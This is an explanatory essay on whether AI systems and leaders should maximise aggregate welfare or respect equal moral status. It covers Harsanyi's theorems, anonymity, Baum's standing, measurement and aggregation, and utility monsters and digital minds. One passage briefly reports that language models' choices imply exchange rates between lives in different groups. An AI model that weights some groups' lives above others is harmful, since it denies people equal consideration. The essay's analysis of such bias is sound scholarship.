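# Aggregate welfare or equal moral status: what AI systems and leaders should optimise, and how an objective can favour some groups

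## What it means to add up welfare and to count people as equals

Aggregate welfare is the total of how well individual lives go, however that total is distributed. Equal moral status is the claim that no person's interests matter more than another's because of who that person is. Anyone who decides for many people, such as a health minister or the designer of an AI system, needs a rule for combining their interests, and most proposals start from one of these two ideas. Utilitarians generally see no conflict between the two, because they think adding up everyone's welfare is how one counts people as equals. Critics reply that a decision-maker can raise the total by neglecting some of the people included in it. Much of the disagreement depends on how the terms are defined.

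### Two meanings of "utility"

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are preferred or better. Economists use "utility" for both, although being preferred and being better are different things. In consumer choice theory and game theory, utility only represents preferences, so X has more utility for a person than Y if and only if the person prefers X to Y. In welfare economics, utility usually represents how good an outcome is for the person. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher Broome says this double usage has done real damage and advises moral philosophers to say "good" or "wellbeing" when that is what they mean.

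The problem is worst where risk is involved. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function for which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, meaning the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The resulting numbers need not be proportional to wellbeing. A person may reasonably prefer one unit of benefit for certain to an even chance of two units or none, and the function then curves to reflect that caution. Broome cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi, whose own theorem is the best-known formal argument for adding up utilities, instead took the numbers to measure the importance that people attach to their needs and interests.

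The two meanings also differ in a way that matters for addition. If a utility function u represents someone's preferences among gambles, then au + b represents the same preferences for any positive number a and any number b. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 1.01 changes none of her choices, but any change in her utility then moves the total by 1% more. Preferences among gambles cannot determine how much one person's unit is worth against another's, so anyone who adds utilities has to get a common scale from somewhere else.

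### Social welfare functions and anonymity

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare levels of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes how an analyst applies one to government policy. The analyst converts each possible outcome into a list of numbers, one for each person's lifetime wellbeing, on a scale that allows comparison between people. The function then ranks the lists. The usual notation is W(u1, u2, ..., un), where u1 is the first person's welfare and n is the number of people.

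The simplest case is the plain sum, W = u1 + u2 + ... + un, which economists call utilitarian. A weighted sum is W = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun, where each a is a welfare weight that multiplies a person's or group's welfare before it is added. A prioritarian function puts each welfare number through a curve that flattens as it rises, then adds up the results, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Maximin chooses the outcome in which the worst-off person or group fares best.

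Anonymity is the formal condition that a social ranking does not change when people swap their welfare levels. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 4. The plain sum is 14, and it is still 14 if they swap levels. If Ana's welfare is instead given a weight of 1.01 and Ben's a weight of 1.00, the total is 14.10 when Ana is better off and 14.04 when Ben is. The weighted sum fails the condition because it ranks the two arrangements differently based only on who is better off.

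Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, illustrates the same idea with voting. Al wants a holiday in the Alps, while Bob and Cait want the beach. Under majority rule the beach wins, and it still wins if Al and Bob swap preferences. If the group always followed Al's preference, the swap would change the result, and Bob and Cait could fairly complain about the rule. Unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto, is also unaffected by such swaps, though it gives quite different results from majority rule. Muñoz concludes that "each counts for one" does not by itself settle whether larger numbers should prevail over smaller ones.

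The plain sum of welfare, the prioritarian functions and maximin are all anonymous, so anonymity rules out favouring particular people but doesn't determine which of these rules to use. It also constrains only how the welfare figures are combined. If an analyst overstates one group's gains, the plain sum of the figures still satisfies anonymity.

### Equal status, consideration, treatment and outcomes

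According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), most contemporary political theorists, including those who want no redistribution of income or power, accept that humans have equal moral worth. This consensus is recent. For much of history, people in power held that some humans were naturally inferior because of their sex, race or class, and discounted their interests, which in the notation above means giving those groups a welfare weight below 1.

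Arneson (2014) distinguishes equal moral status from the idea that it is valuable for people to end up equally well off, and from the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. One can hold that everyone has the same dignity and reject both ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between treating people as equals, which means showing them equal concern and respect, and equal treatment, which means giving them the same amount of everything. The entry adds that moral equality alone does not imply any particular theory of just distribution, and that rival theories are different interpretations of it.

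Equal consideration, the interpretation closest to the utilitarian sum, means giving the same weight to like interests, whoever has them. Peter Singer formulates it this way in *Practical Ethics*. *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* notes that he offers it as an ethical principle, not as a claim that people are in fact alike.

A small example shows how equal treatment, equal consideration, equal outcomes and equal moral status differ. A clinic has ten hours of physiotherapy for two patients. Ana has a sprained wrist, which two hours will heal completely. Ben has a broken hip and benefits from every hour he gets, though even ten would leave him with a limp. Equal treatment gives them five hours each and wastes three of Ana's. Equal consideration gives the same weight to the same amount of relief, whoever receives it, which suggests about two hours for Ana and eight for Ben. The clinic could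 achieve equal outcomes only by leaving Ana's wrist partly unhealed, so that she ends up no better off than Ben. Equal moral status is compatible with the first two allocations, but it forbids cutting Ben's hours because of his caste or religion.

Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives each person the same quantity, from proportional equality, which gives each person what they are due. Aristocrats and meritocrats have always been able to accept proportional equality, even though it sounds egalitarian, because they have their own views of who is due what. Likewise, the principle "treat like cases alike" has no content until someone specifies which similarities count.

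### One hundred patients and fifty courses of treatment

Suppose that 100 patients are equally ill. Eighty belong to group A and 20 to group B, and a hospital has 50 courses of treatment, one per patient. Each course produces the same gain, which we can set at 1, and an untreated patient gains nothing. The hospital could give all 50 courses to A, or it could split them 40 and 10, in proportion to the size of the groups. (An even split between the groups, 25 each, would leave B with more courses than patients.)

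If the gains are equal, the total is 50 however the hospital divides the courses. Now suppose the objective values A's gain from a course at 1.01 and keeps B's at 1.00.

| Courses to A | Courses to B | Total, equal gains | Total, A's gain at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50.50 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 50.40 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 50.30 |

If a is the number of courses that go to A, the total is 1.01a + 1.00(50 − a), which simplifies to 50 + 0.01a. The total rises with every course moved from B to A, and A has more than 50 patients, so a maximiser gives A all 50 courses. Compared with the proportional split, this raises the total by 0.1, or about a fifth of one per cent, and reduces a B patient's chance of treatment from one in two to zero.

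A 1% larger gain per patient is enough to give A all 50 courses because a maximiser uses the gains only to rank patients. A gain of 1.0001 for A would produce the same allocation. If the hospital instead divided the courses in proportion to each group's size weighted by its gain, A would get about 40.1 and B about 9.9, and hardly anyone would notice the bias. If B had the gain of 1.01 instead of A, all 20 of B's patients would be treated and only 30 of A's 80, so B's small size is not why it loses out.

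Real cases are seldom this stark, because patients differ in how much they stand to gain. Where those differences are large, an extra 1% for one group changes the decision only for the few people near the cut-off. The bias also matters less when treatment is less scarce. With 90 courses, the maximiser would treat all of A and half of B, and with 100 the bias would have no effect. The danger is greatest when many people have nearly equal claims and there is not enough treatment for everyone.

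The figure of 1.01 could arise in different ways, and the sum comes out the same in each. Patients in A may really benefit 1% more from the drug. The plain sum then gives equal weight to equal interests, and a utilitarian can say that nobody's status has suffered. Someone may instead have given members of A a welfare weight of 1.01, which violates anonymity. Or the true gains may be equal, but the hospital's measure of benefit slightly overstates A's. In that case the function is anonymous and the designer may be sincerely impartial, but B still gets nothing.

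When every patient would gain equally, any way of handing out the 50 courses leaves 50 people at the higher level of welfare and 50 at the lower one. The allocations differ only in who is at which level, so every anonymous social welfare function, including maximin, ranks giving all the courses to A as high as the 40–10 split. Most people would probably think excluding B is worse, but they need a reason other than the welfare levels, such as the chance each patient had or the hospital's grounds for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one possible reason, the presumption of equality, which puts the burden of proof on whoever favours unequal shares.

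### Standing, measurement and aggregation

The choices implicit in the hospital's objective also arise for other objectives. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) sorts them into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

Baum was writing about proposals to have an AI system take its ethics from society. One is "coherent extrapolated volition", where the system works out what humanity would want if people were better informed and had thought longer. Another is "bottom-up" ethics, where it learns from the people it deals with. Baum argues that the designers cannot avoid imposing their own views, although part of the appeal of these proposals is that they seem not to. This is because society has no single aggregate view, and different answers on standing, measurement and aggregation produce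 different results. Nor can the designers leave these questions to the system, since its answer depends on how they set it up. Baum compares this to the extension of the vote to women, which in the United States and elsewhere required a vote among men.

Each choice can greatly change the result. A self-driving car that learns its speed from its occupants gives no standing to the people who live with its pollution. On measurement, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A system would learn to speed from watching her drive, but to save energy from giving her a questionnaire. A review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future found annual rates from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. On aggregation, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up vulgarities from a minority of users who interacted with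 it repeatedly, because each interaction was in effect a vote. One vote per person might have prevented that, but it would also allow a majority to override a minority every time.

These examples concern people's ethical views, but Baum points out that a designer who simply programs in "maximise total welfare" still has to decide, for instance, whether the welfare of future generations counts. The hospital likewise has to decide whether patients without insurance are among the 100, what "gain" means (perhaps years of life or later earnings), and whether to add the gains or combine them some other way. Leaving people out has the same effect on the total as giving their welfare a weight of zero.

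### Why leaders and AI systems face the same question

Governments have had to answer this question for much longer. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that the United States Constitution twice names the "general Welfare" as an aim, but that neither the Constitution nor later Acts of Congress and Supreme Court decisions clarify what it means. Economists who advise on policy therefore have to assume a social welfare function on the public's behalf. Manski warns that they sometimes choose one that justifies the policy they already favoured.

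In the 1930s and 1940s a group of economists tried to avoid the choice by making no comparisons between one person's welfare and another's. Their "new welfare economics" used Pareto efficiency alone, which rules out a policy only when some alternative would be better for everyone. This leaves most practical questions unanswered. In the hospital, every allocation that uses all 50 courses on 50 patients is efficient, because nobody else can get treatment unless someone loses it, so the criterion does not settle whether B should be shut out. Later economists judged the programme a failure on its own terms. Baum reaches much the same conclusion about AI designers, that anyone who sets up a decision procedure for others has to decide how those people's interests combine.

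A leader and an AI system are likely to handle a difference of 1% differently. A hospital director who sees 1.01 against 1.00 may well attribute it to measurement error and split the courses. Software that maximises the objective as written will not split them, and it will repeat the exclusion in every hospital that installs it. The number can also arise without anyone deliberately choosing it. Researchers have used language models' choices to infer exchange rates between lives in different groups, that is, how many lives in one group count as much as one life in another.

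## The case that adding up welfare treats people as equals

The utilitarian case for treating aggregate welfare and equal moral status as one aim combines an old, simple idea about fairness with a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955.

### Bentham's dictum and Singer's principle

The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made utilitarianism widely known. In 1861, John Stuart Mill reported Bentham's dictum as "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", and held that the greatest-happiness principle has no meaning without it. Herbert Spencer had objected that utilitarians were relying on a more basic principle, that everyone has an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that this equality was the principle of utility itself, because the principle holds that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. He added that if the principle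 presupposes anything, it is only that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities.

Mill inferred from the dictum that everyone has an equal claim to the means of happiness, but he let the general interest limit that claim. According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators usually read the dictum as a reminder to legislators to leave nobody out of the calculation rather than as a grant of rights, because the total can override any one person's interests.

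Singer's principle of equal consideration is more exact, since it also specifies how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a policy would give Ana 3 units of welfare, take 2 from Ben, and affect nobody else. Someone who rejects it for Ben's sake is weighting his welfare at least 1.5 times as heavily as Ana's, and a utilitarian will ask what about Ben could justify this. In *Rights, Utility, and Universalization*, R. M. Hare found it "rather mysterious" that critics who prize equal concern and respect object when utilitarians give equal interests equal weight. He thought this rule led directly to Bentham's formula.

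Treating people as equals doesn't lead directly to adding up their welfare. A critic can reply that Ben's claim is stronger because he is worse off, and that she would say the same of Ana if their positions were reversed. Prioritarians reason this way, and their functions are as anonymous as the plain sum. The early utilitarians did little to justify summing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham tells his readers to sum without explaining why, and that Mill says little more than that the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, include Hare among those who took summing for granted.

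### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum of people's welfare without using addition in his premises. Those premises are about prospects, which are options with some chance of each of various outcomes.

1. Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
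2. The social ranking, the one that a leader or planner uses to decide for everyone, satisfies them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking is also indifferent between them. This is Pareto indifference.

The axioms in the first two premises come in several versions, but a common list has four. Completeness means the ranking covers every pair of prospects. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both options does not change which is better. Continuity rules out infinite stakes by requiring that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

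In Mongin's (1994) statement of the conclusion, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. In the earlier notation, W = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun + b. The constant b does not affect any choice. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights, but every weight must be positive under a stronger Pareto premise, which adds that a prospect is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

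The proof usually involves linear algebra, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a version that uses only coin tosses and substitution. Ana's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1, and the same goes for Ben. An outcome has a utility of 0.6 for Ana if she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst. W(0.6, 0.5) is the social value of giving Ana a utility of 0.6 and Ben a utility of 0.5, and W(0, 0) is set at 0.

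1. Compare two plans that depend on a fair coin. Under the "together" plan, heads gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.5, and tails gives both of them 0. Under the "apart" plan, heads gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben 0.5.
2. Ana has an even chance of 0.6 or 0 under either plan, and Ben has an even chance of 0.5 or 0. Both are indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the plans are equally good socially.
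3. The social ranking follows expected utility, so the value of each plan is the average of the values of its two outcomes. Setting the averages equal and doubling both sides gives W(0.6, 0.5) = W(0.6, 0) + W(0, 0.5). The social value has split into a part for Ana and a part for Ben.
4. Now hold Ben at 0. Ana is indifferent between 0.6 for certain and a 60% chance of 1, so the social ranking must be indifferent as well, and W(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, 0.5) = 0.5 × W(0, 1).

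Ana's weight, aA, is W(1, 0), and Ben's, aB, is W(0, 1). The same argument works for any numbers, so W = aAuA + aBuB for every outcome, and it extends to larger groups. It assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur alongside any outcome for Ben, which Harsanyi did not state until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because ethics can consider cases that are merely possible.

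Most of the controversy is about the second step. Under the "together" plan, Ana and Ben always do well or badly at the same time, whereas the "apart" plan always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who values equality in itself will prefer the first plan, and Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for prospects. A utilitarian would question whom that preference benefits, since neither Ana nor Ben has any stake in it. Other critics attack the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond, for instance, doubted that independence should govern a social ranking. Unanimity also carries less weight when it rests on mistaken beliefs about the odds. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued on this ground for deferring to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

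Harsanyi had another argument that doesn't involve gambles, based on a theorem that Marcus Fleming proved in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation has no bearing on which outcome is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this also yields a sum of utilities. An egalitarian will probably reject this premise too, because a benefit to Ana may widen or narrow inequality depending on how a third person is doing.

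### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already published another argument for adding up welfare in 1953. In it, an observer must choose a policy without knowing who in society she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. When she imagines being someone else, she takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so she can't dismiss their pleasures on the ground that she doesn't share them. Harsanyi took a choice made under these conditions to be what an impartial moral judgement is. If the observer follows the expected-utility axioms and there are n people, the value of a policy to her is their average utility, (u1 + u2 + ... + un)/n. For a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total.

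In the hospital with 100 patients, the observer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being each of them. If patients in group A really gain 1.01 from treatment, giving A all 50 courses is worth 0.505 to her and the 40–10 split is worth 0.504, so she will choose to give group B none. If the gains are equal, both options are worth 0.5 and she is indifferent. Her impartiality can therefore leave B's patients with no chance of treatment, because she treats being in group B as just one possible outcome. John Rawls later put a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance" and argued for maximin instead.

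The observer's equal chances do not guarantee equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's statement that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates", but she still has to compare one life with another. Ana's scale and Ben's both run from 0 to 1, and the observer must judge how the gap between Ana's worst and best outcomes compares with Ben's. If she judges Ana's gap to be twice as wide, the same change on Ana's scale moves the observer's average twice as much as it would on Ben's. The equal chances apply only after she has made that comparison, and they don't show whether she made it well.

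### Equal weights need further premises

The aggregation theorem also leaves open how much each person's welfare counts. W = uA + uB satisfies all its premises, and so does W = 20uA + uB. Suppose one policy gives Ana 1 unit and Ben nothing, and another gives Ben 15 units and Ana nothing. The first formula favours the policy that helps Ben, by 15 to 1, while the second favours the one that helps Ana, by 20 to 15. Neither formula breaks the Pareto premise, because it applies only when nobody disagrees about which policy is better, and Ana and Ben do. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more.

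The weight of 20 is also easy to hide. Because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, an analyst can multiply Ana's utilities by 20, call the result vA, and write W = vA + uB. This looks like an unweighted sum but leads to the same decisions as the weighted one. When Harsanyi's conclusion appears as an unweighted sum, the writer has chosen scales that make the weights equal. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, concedes that the theorem gives at most weighted utilitarianism.

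Two more premises are needed to get from there to equality. One is interpersonal comparability, meaning that it makes sense to say whether Ana is better or worse off than Ben. The other is anonymity, which on a common scale rules out a weight of 20 for Ana just as it rules out one of 1.01. The general proof is short. For any two welfare levels w and v, anonymity requires

uA(w) + uB(v) = uA(v) + uB(w).

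Rearranging gives uB(v) − uA(v) = uB(w) − uA(w), so the gap between the two functions is the same at every level of welfare. A constant gap does not affect how outcomes compare, so the social ranking can use a single function for everybody.

The sum uA + uB is impartial only if Ana's and Ben's welfare are measured on a common scale. If an analyst had recorded Ana's welfare in units 20 times as large as Ben's, 20uA + uB would be the impartial rule and uA + uB would be biased against her, much as adding metres to centimetres gives the wrong total unless one is converted first. The formula alone doesn't show whether the units match. Manski observes that economists have commonly just presumed that utilities are comparable. Karni and Weymark (2024) instead use one of several ways to set a common scale: they run each person's scale from 0 to 1 and add an axiom of impartiality between two people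 whose opposed preferences are equally strong.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem provides a way to compare different people's utilities. Broome held that it presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if she compared people's utilities, just as a rational gambler must act as if she assigned probabilities. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, one of the proposals for AI ethics that Baum discussed. A system that meets the premises maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the premises do not determine the weights. The system will have weights even if its designer does not choose them.

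### Whether expected utility measures welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the weights. The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people rank gambles and need not be proportional to welfare. If they are not, Harsanyi has not shown that W is a sum of welfare.

The difference affects which theory the theorem supports. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare, so each extra unit of welfare adds less utility. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, it is about 3.2, although total welfare is still 10. Adding up utilities then gives priority to the worse off, so the theorem would support prioritarianism.

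Harsanyi replied that Sen was only disguising his own utilitarianism. He saw no point in refusing to call these utilities welfare if policy ought to maximise their sum. This does not really answer Sen, who believed he could judge welfare gains by introspection, without thinking about gambles.

A more direct answer is that the two quantities do match. They would if a prospect were better for someone exactly when its expected welfare was higher, a principle Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. Broome notes that this looks implausible, because it implies that a gamble with even odds of doubling a person's welfare or destroying it is as good for her as keeping what she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support for the principle. Once anonymity holds, everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone. They suggest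 that risk neutrality stands out as the candidate because it is symmetrical. That seems a weak reason to override the caution many people show about their own lives.

Their argument that the theorem matters even if Sen is right is stronger. The theorem links the correct attitude to risk within one life to the correct attitude to inequality between lives, so neutrality about risk in welfare goes with utilitarianism, and caution goes with priority to the worse off. Someone who accepts the premises and wants a prioritarian social ranking must therefore accept that gambles with welfare are bad for individuals, to a degree that matches the priority given to the worse off.

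Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She gives the example of movers with cubic boxes. They can agree which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In her view, "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, because people could say which life was better for someone but not by how much. She therefore thinks Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to fix the amounts, as physicists since Einstein have fixed the meaning of "mass".

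If she is right, Harsanyi can call his result utilitarian, but the theorem still supports adding up only von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A health ministry that adds up years of healthy life cannot appeal to the theorem unless people are risk-neutral about those years. Many would surely take five healthy years for certain over an even chance of ten or none. For them, a sum of healthy years is not a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the ministry needs another argument for using it.

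### Kymlicka's two readings

Someone who accepts all of these premises can still adopt total welfare as the objective for two quite different reasons, which the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished in 1988. *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism* (Eyal 2014) quotes Kymlicka's account of the first. On this account, utilitarianism begins with the problem of how to treat distinct people fairly, and solves it by giving each person's interests equal weight. Maximisation is "a by-product" of a procedure for combining preferences fairly. Kymlicka placed Bentham, Harsanyi and the philosopher James Griffin here, and noted that Hare thought utilitarianism could be defended in this way.

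On the other reading, the basic duty is to bring about the most valuable state of affairs. People matter because welfare occurs in them, and they count equally because a unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total whoever has it. The two readings can give different answers when a decision affects how many people there will be. A hundred people at a welfare level of 10 make a total of 1,000, and two hundred at a level of 6 make 1,200. The larger population is therefore better if the aim is to maximise welfare, even if the first hundred people are worse off. But people who would never exist have no claim to be created if the aim is fairness to people with interests.

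Eyal finds a fallacy in Kymlicka's account. Kymlicka classifies theories by why they consider an act right. By that test, someone who thinks an act is right because it gives everyone equal consideration, and only incidentally because it maximises utility, is not a utilitarian of any kind. The label hardly matters here, but Eyal's point shows a weakness in the first reading. If equal consideration is the foundation, showing that it requires a different rule would give a reason to stop adding up welfare.

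Utilitarians who start from good outcomes can reject the idea that people are mere containers for welfare. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes Connie, who feels no more torn choosing which of two people to save than she would choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. She is making a moral mistake, because she treats the two people as interchangeable. Chappell argues that each person's happiness is a distinct good with equal weight, not part of a single good called global happiness. Connie should therefore regret the loss of whichever person she does not save, though this does not change whom she ought to save.

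A designer who accepts the first reading uses the sum to summarise a fair procedure. She has to check that nobody is missing, that the scales match and that the weights are equal, because a total that fails any of these checks is not justified. A designer who accepts the second reading treats the total as the goal, so mistakes matter to her to the extent that they lower it. Suppose the hospital's software overstates group A's gains by 1% when the true gains are equal. B's patients get nothing, but the true total is still 50, so the second designer has no reason to pay for an audit that would catch the error. She would want to correct only an error that sent treatment to people who gained less from it. The first designer has a reason to correct this one, because the software gave B's patients less weight than others with the same need, but she cannot use the sum to measure how much the correction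 matters.

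## Objections from separate persons, very large gainers and fair chances

Even if a designer includes everyone in the total, measures their welfare on the same scale and weights it equally, the people who lose by the result may still have a complaint. Philosophers and economists have proposed several explanations of that complaint. Some of these thinkers would replace adding up welfare, while others would only limit it.

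### Whether summing treats many persons as one

Ana lets a dentist hurt her for an hour today to avoid three hours of toothache next month. This is sensible because the pain and the relief are both hers. If an hour of pain for Ben would spare Ana the three hours instead, the net saving would still be 3 − 1 = 2 hours of pain, but Ben would get nothing in return. Rawls (1971) argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In his view, utilitarians take the way one prudent person balances her own gains and losses and apply it to a whole society, by imagining a spectator who feels everyone's desires as though they belonged to one mind.

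Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, made much the same point about sacrifices for the social good. Ben makes the sacrifice and Ana benefits, and there is no social being who sacrifices now and benefits later. Yet Nozick and Rawls drew almost opposite conclusions. Rawls wanted institutions that do as well as possible for the worst-off group, including through the taxes this requires, while Nozick thought that redistributive taxation violates people's rights. So the separateness of persons can hardly settle by itself how to combine their interests.

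The objection's explanation of why people add up welfare fits Harsanyi's impartial observer fairly well, because she imagines living every life in turn. It fits his aggregation theorem less well, because the theorem has no observer and the addition follows from a premise about unanimity. A follower of Rawls could still reject the theorem's premise that the social ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms, by arguing that those axioms describe a single rational agent and a society isn't one.

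Derek Parfit gave what is probably the best reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished compensating a person for a burden from outweighing that burden. Utilitarians can accept that Ana's relief does not compensate Ben, because they claim only that three hours of pain matter more than one.

Rawls's own rule, maximin, also imposes losses without compensation, as do most others. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 4. A prioritarian who adds up square roots would take 1.2 units from Ana to give Ben 1, because √8.8 + √5 is about 5.20 and √10 + √4 is about 5.16. A follower of maximin would take as many as 5. Ana gets nothing back in either case. If an uncompensated loss were enough to rule out a policy, every acceptable policy would have to leave nobody worse off, and the new welfare economists had already found that this requirement settles few decisions.

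The remaining worry is how much one person can lose. Maximising the sum would mean taking 999 units from Ben if a thousand others would each gain 1 unit, and enough small gains could justify any loss. Chappell's view that each person's happiness is a distinct good answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable, but it allows the same trade. Rawls's objection therefore gives a reason to limit what any one person can lose, but it does not show that adding up welfare is a mistake or where the limit should be.

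### Utility monsters and digital minds

Among ordinary people, maximising total welfare tends to spread resources out. Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, gives the example of taking $1 billion from Elon Musk, who wouldn't notice, and giving $100,000 each to 10,000 working-class people, for whom it could pay for better health care or a child's education. This raises total welfare because extra money does less for people who already have a lot, but that is a fact about human beings that the utilitarian rule does not guarantee.

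Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than the people who make it lose, however much the monster already has. Maximising total welfare would then mean giving it everything, even though everyone else would lose. Parfit doubted that anyone could really imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. But he pointed out that population size can have the same effect, since we can imagine a very large number of lives.

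Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI could make such beings real. They distinguish two ways a digital mind might have a stronger claim than a person. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients are possible because the psychological capacities that give humans their status could exist to a higher degree. Others hold that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

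Let e be the welfare that a being gets from one unit of resources, and s the weight that its status gives to its welfare. That unit adds s × e to the total. Suppose both numbers are 1 for a human. A super-beneficiary with e = 1,000 and s = 1 then has the same claim on the next unit as a super-patient with e = 1 and s = 1,000. Equal moral status sets s at 1 for everyone, which removes the super-patient's extra claim but not the super-beneficiary's. A maximiser will then give each unit to whoever has the highest e, so humans get nothing unless the super-beneficiary's e eventually falls to the human level. The hospital excluded group B for the same reason in the case where patients in group A really did gain 1.01.

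Shulman and Bostrom describe several routes to a high e, some of which don't require digital minds to feel any unusual happiness. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. It would then support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, so e would be 120 if a month is equally good for a person and a digital mind. Faster hardware might also let a digital mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. And because software is easy to copy, the number of digital minds could grow very quickly.

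Their argument about pleasure is more speculative. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal raises its expected number of offspring by nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but an engineer designing a mind would not have to copy that imbalance.

If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could make minds whose wishes are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a particular red button at least once. Making a preference unusually strong is harder, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Standardising the scales mostly prevents any mind from dominating through strength of preference, but a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a person. Setting weights by bargaining power avoids that result but, as Shulman and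 Bostrom acknowledge, comes close to "might makes right".

They add that the problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Most moral views give some weight to need or benefit when a government distributes aid, and digital minds could have very strong claims on both grounds without anyone violating a human's rights.

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, answers Nozick with a monster that starts in unimaginable agony, which small sacrifices by other people would greatly relieve. It seems much less absurd that people should make these sacrifices, which suggests that part of the original intuition comes from picturing a being that is already well off. I expect many people would accept that explanation for some sacrifices and still refuse to give up their lives.

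Parfit's version with large numbers raises a further difficulty for the critic. If ten thousand digital minds each have as much to lose as a person does, refusing to count them equally looks like a denial of equal moral status. The critic can question whether these minds have anything to lose. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. If so, today's systems may have no claim to resources for their own sake. But some accounts of welfare require only preferences, not consciousness, and an argument about current architectures does not cover every mind someone might build.

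### Hong's group prioritarianism

Replacing the sum with a rule that favours the worse off does little to help humans. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's wellbeing. If the human's wellbeing is 1, replacing her with them raises the total from 1 to 1,000. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each individual's wellbeing sees a smaller increase, from 1 to 10 × √100 = 100, but still favours the replacement. Even if wellbeing above the best human level didn't count, there would be ten good lives instead of one.

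Hong then repeats the step in a world of 100 humans. Each replacement makes things better, so by transitivity a world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries is better than any mixture. The average also rises at every step. Maximin gives the same final answer, because the worst-off member of any mixed population is a human.

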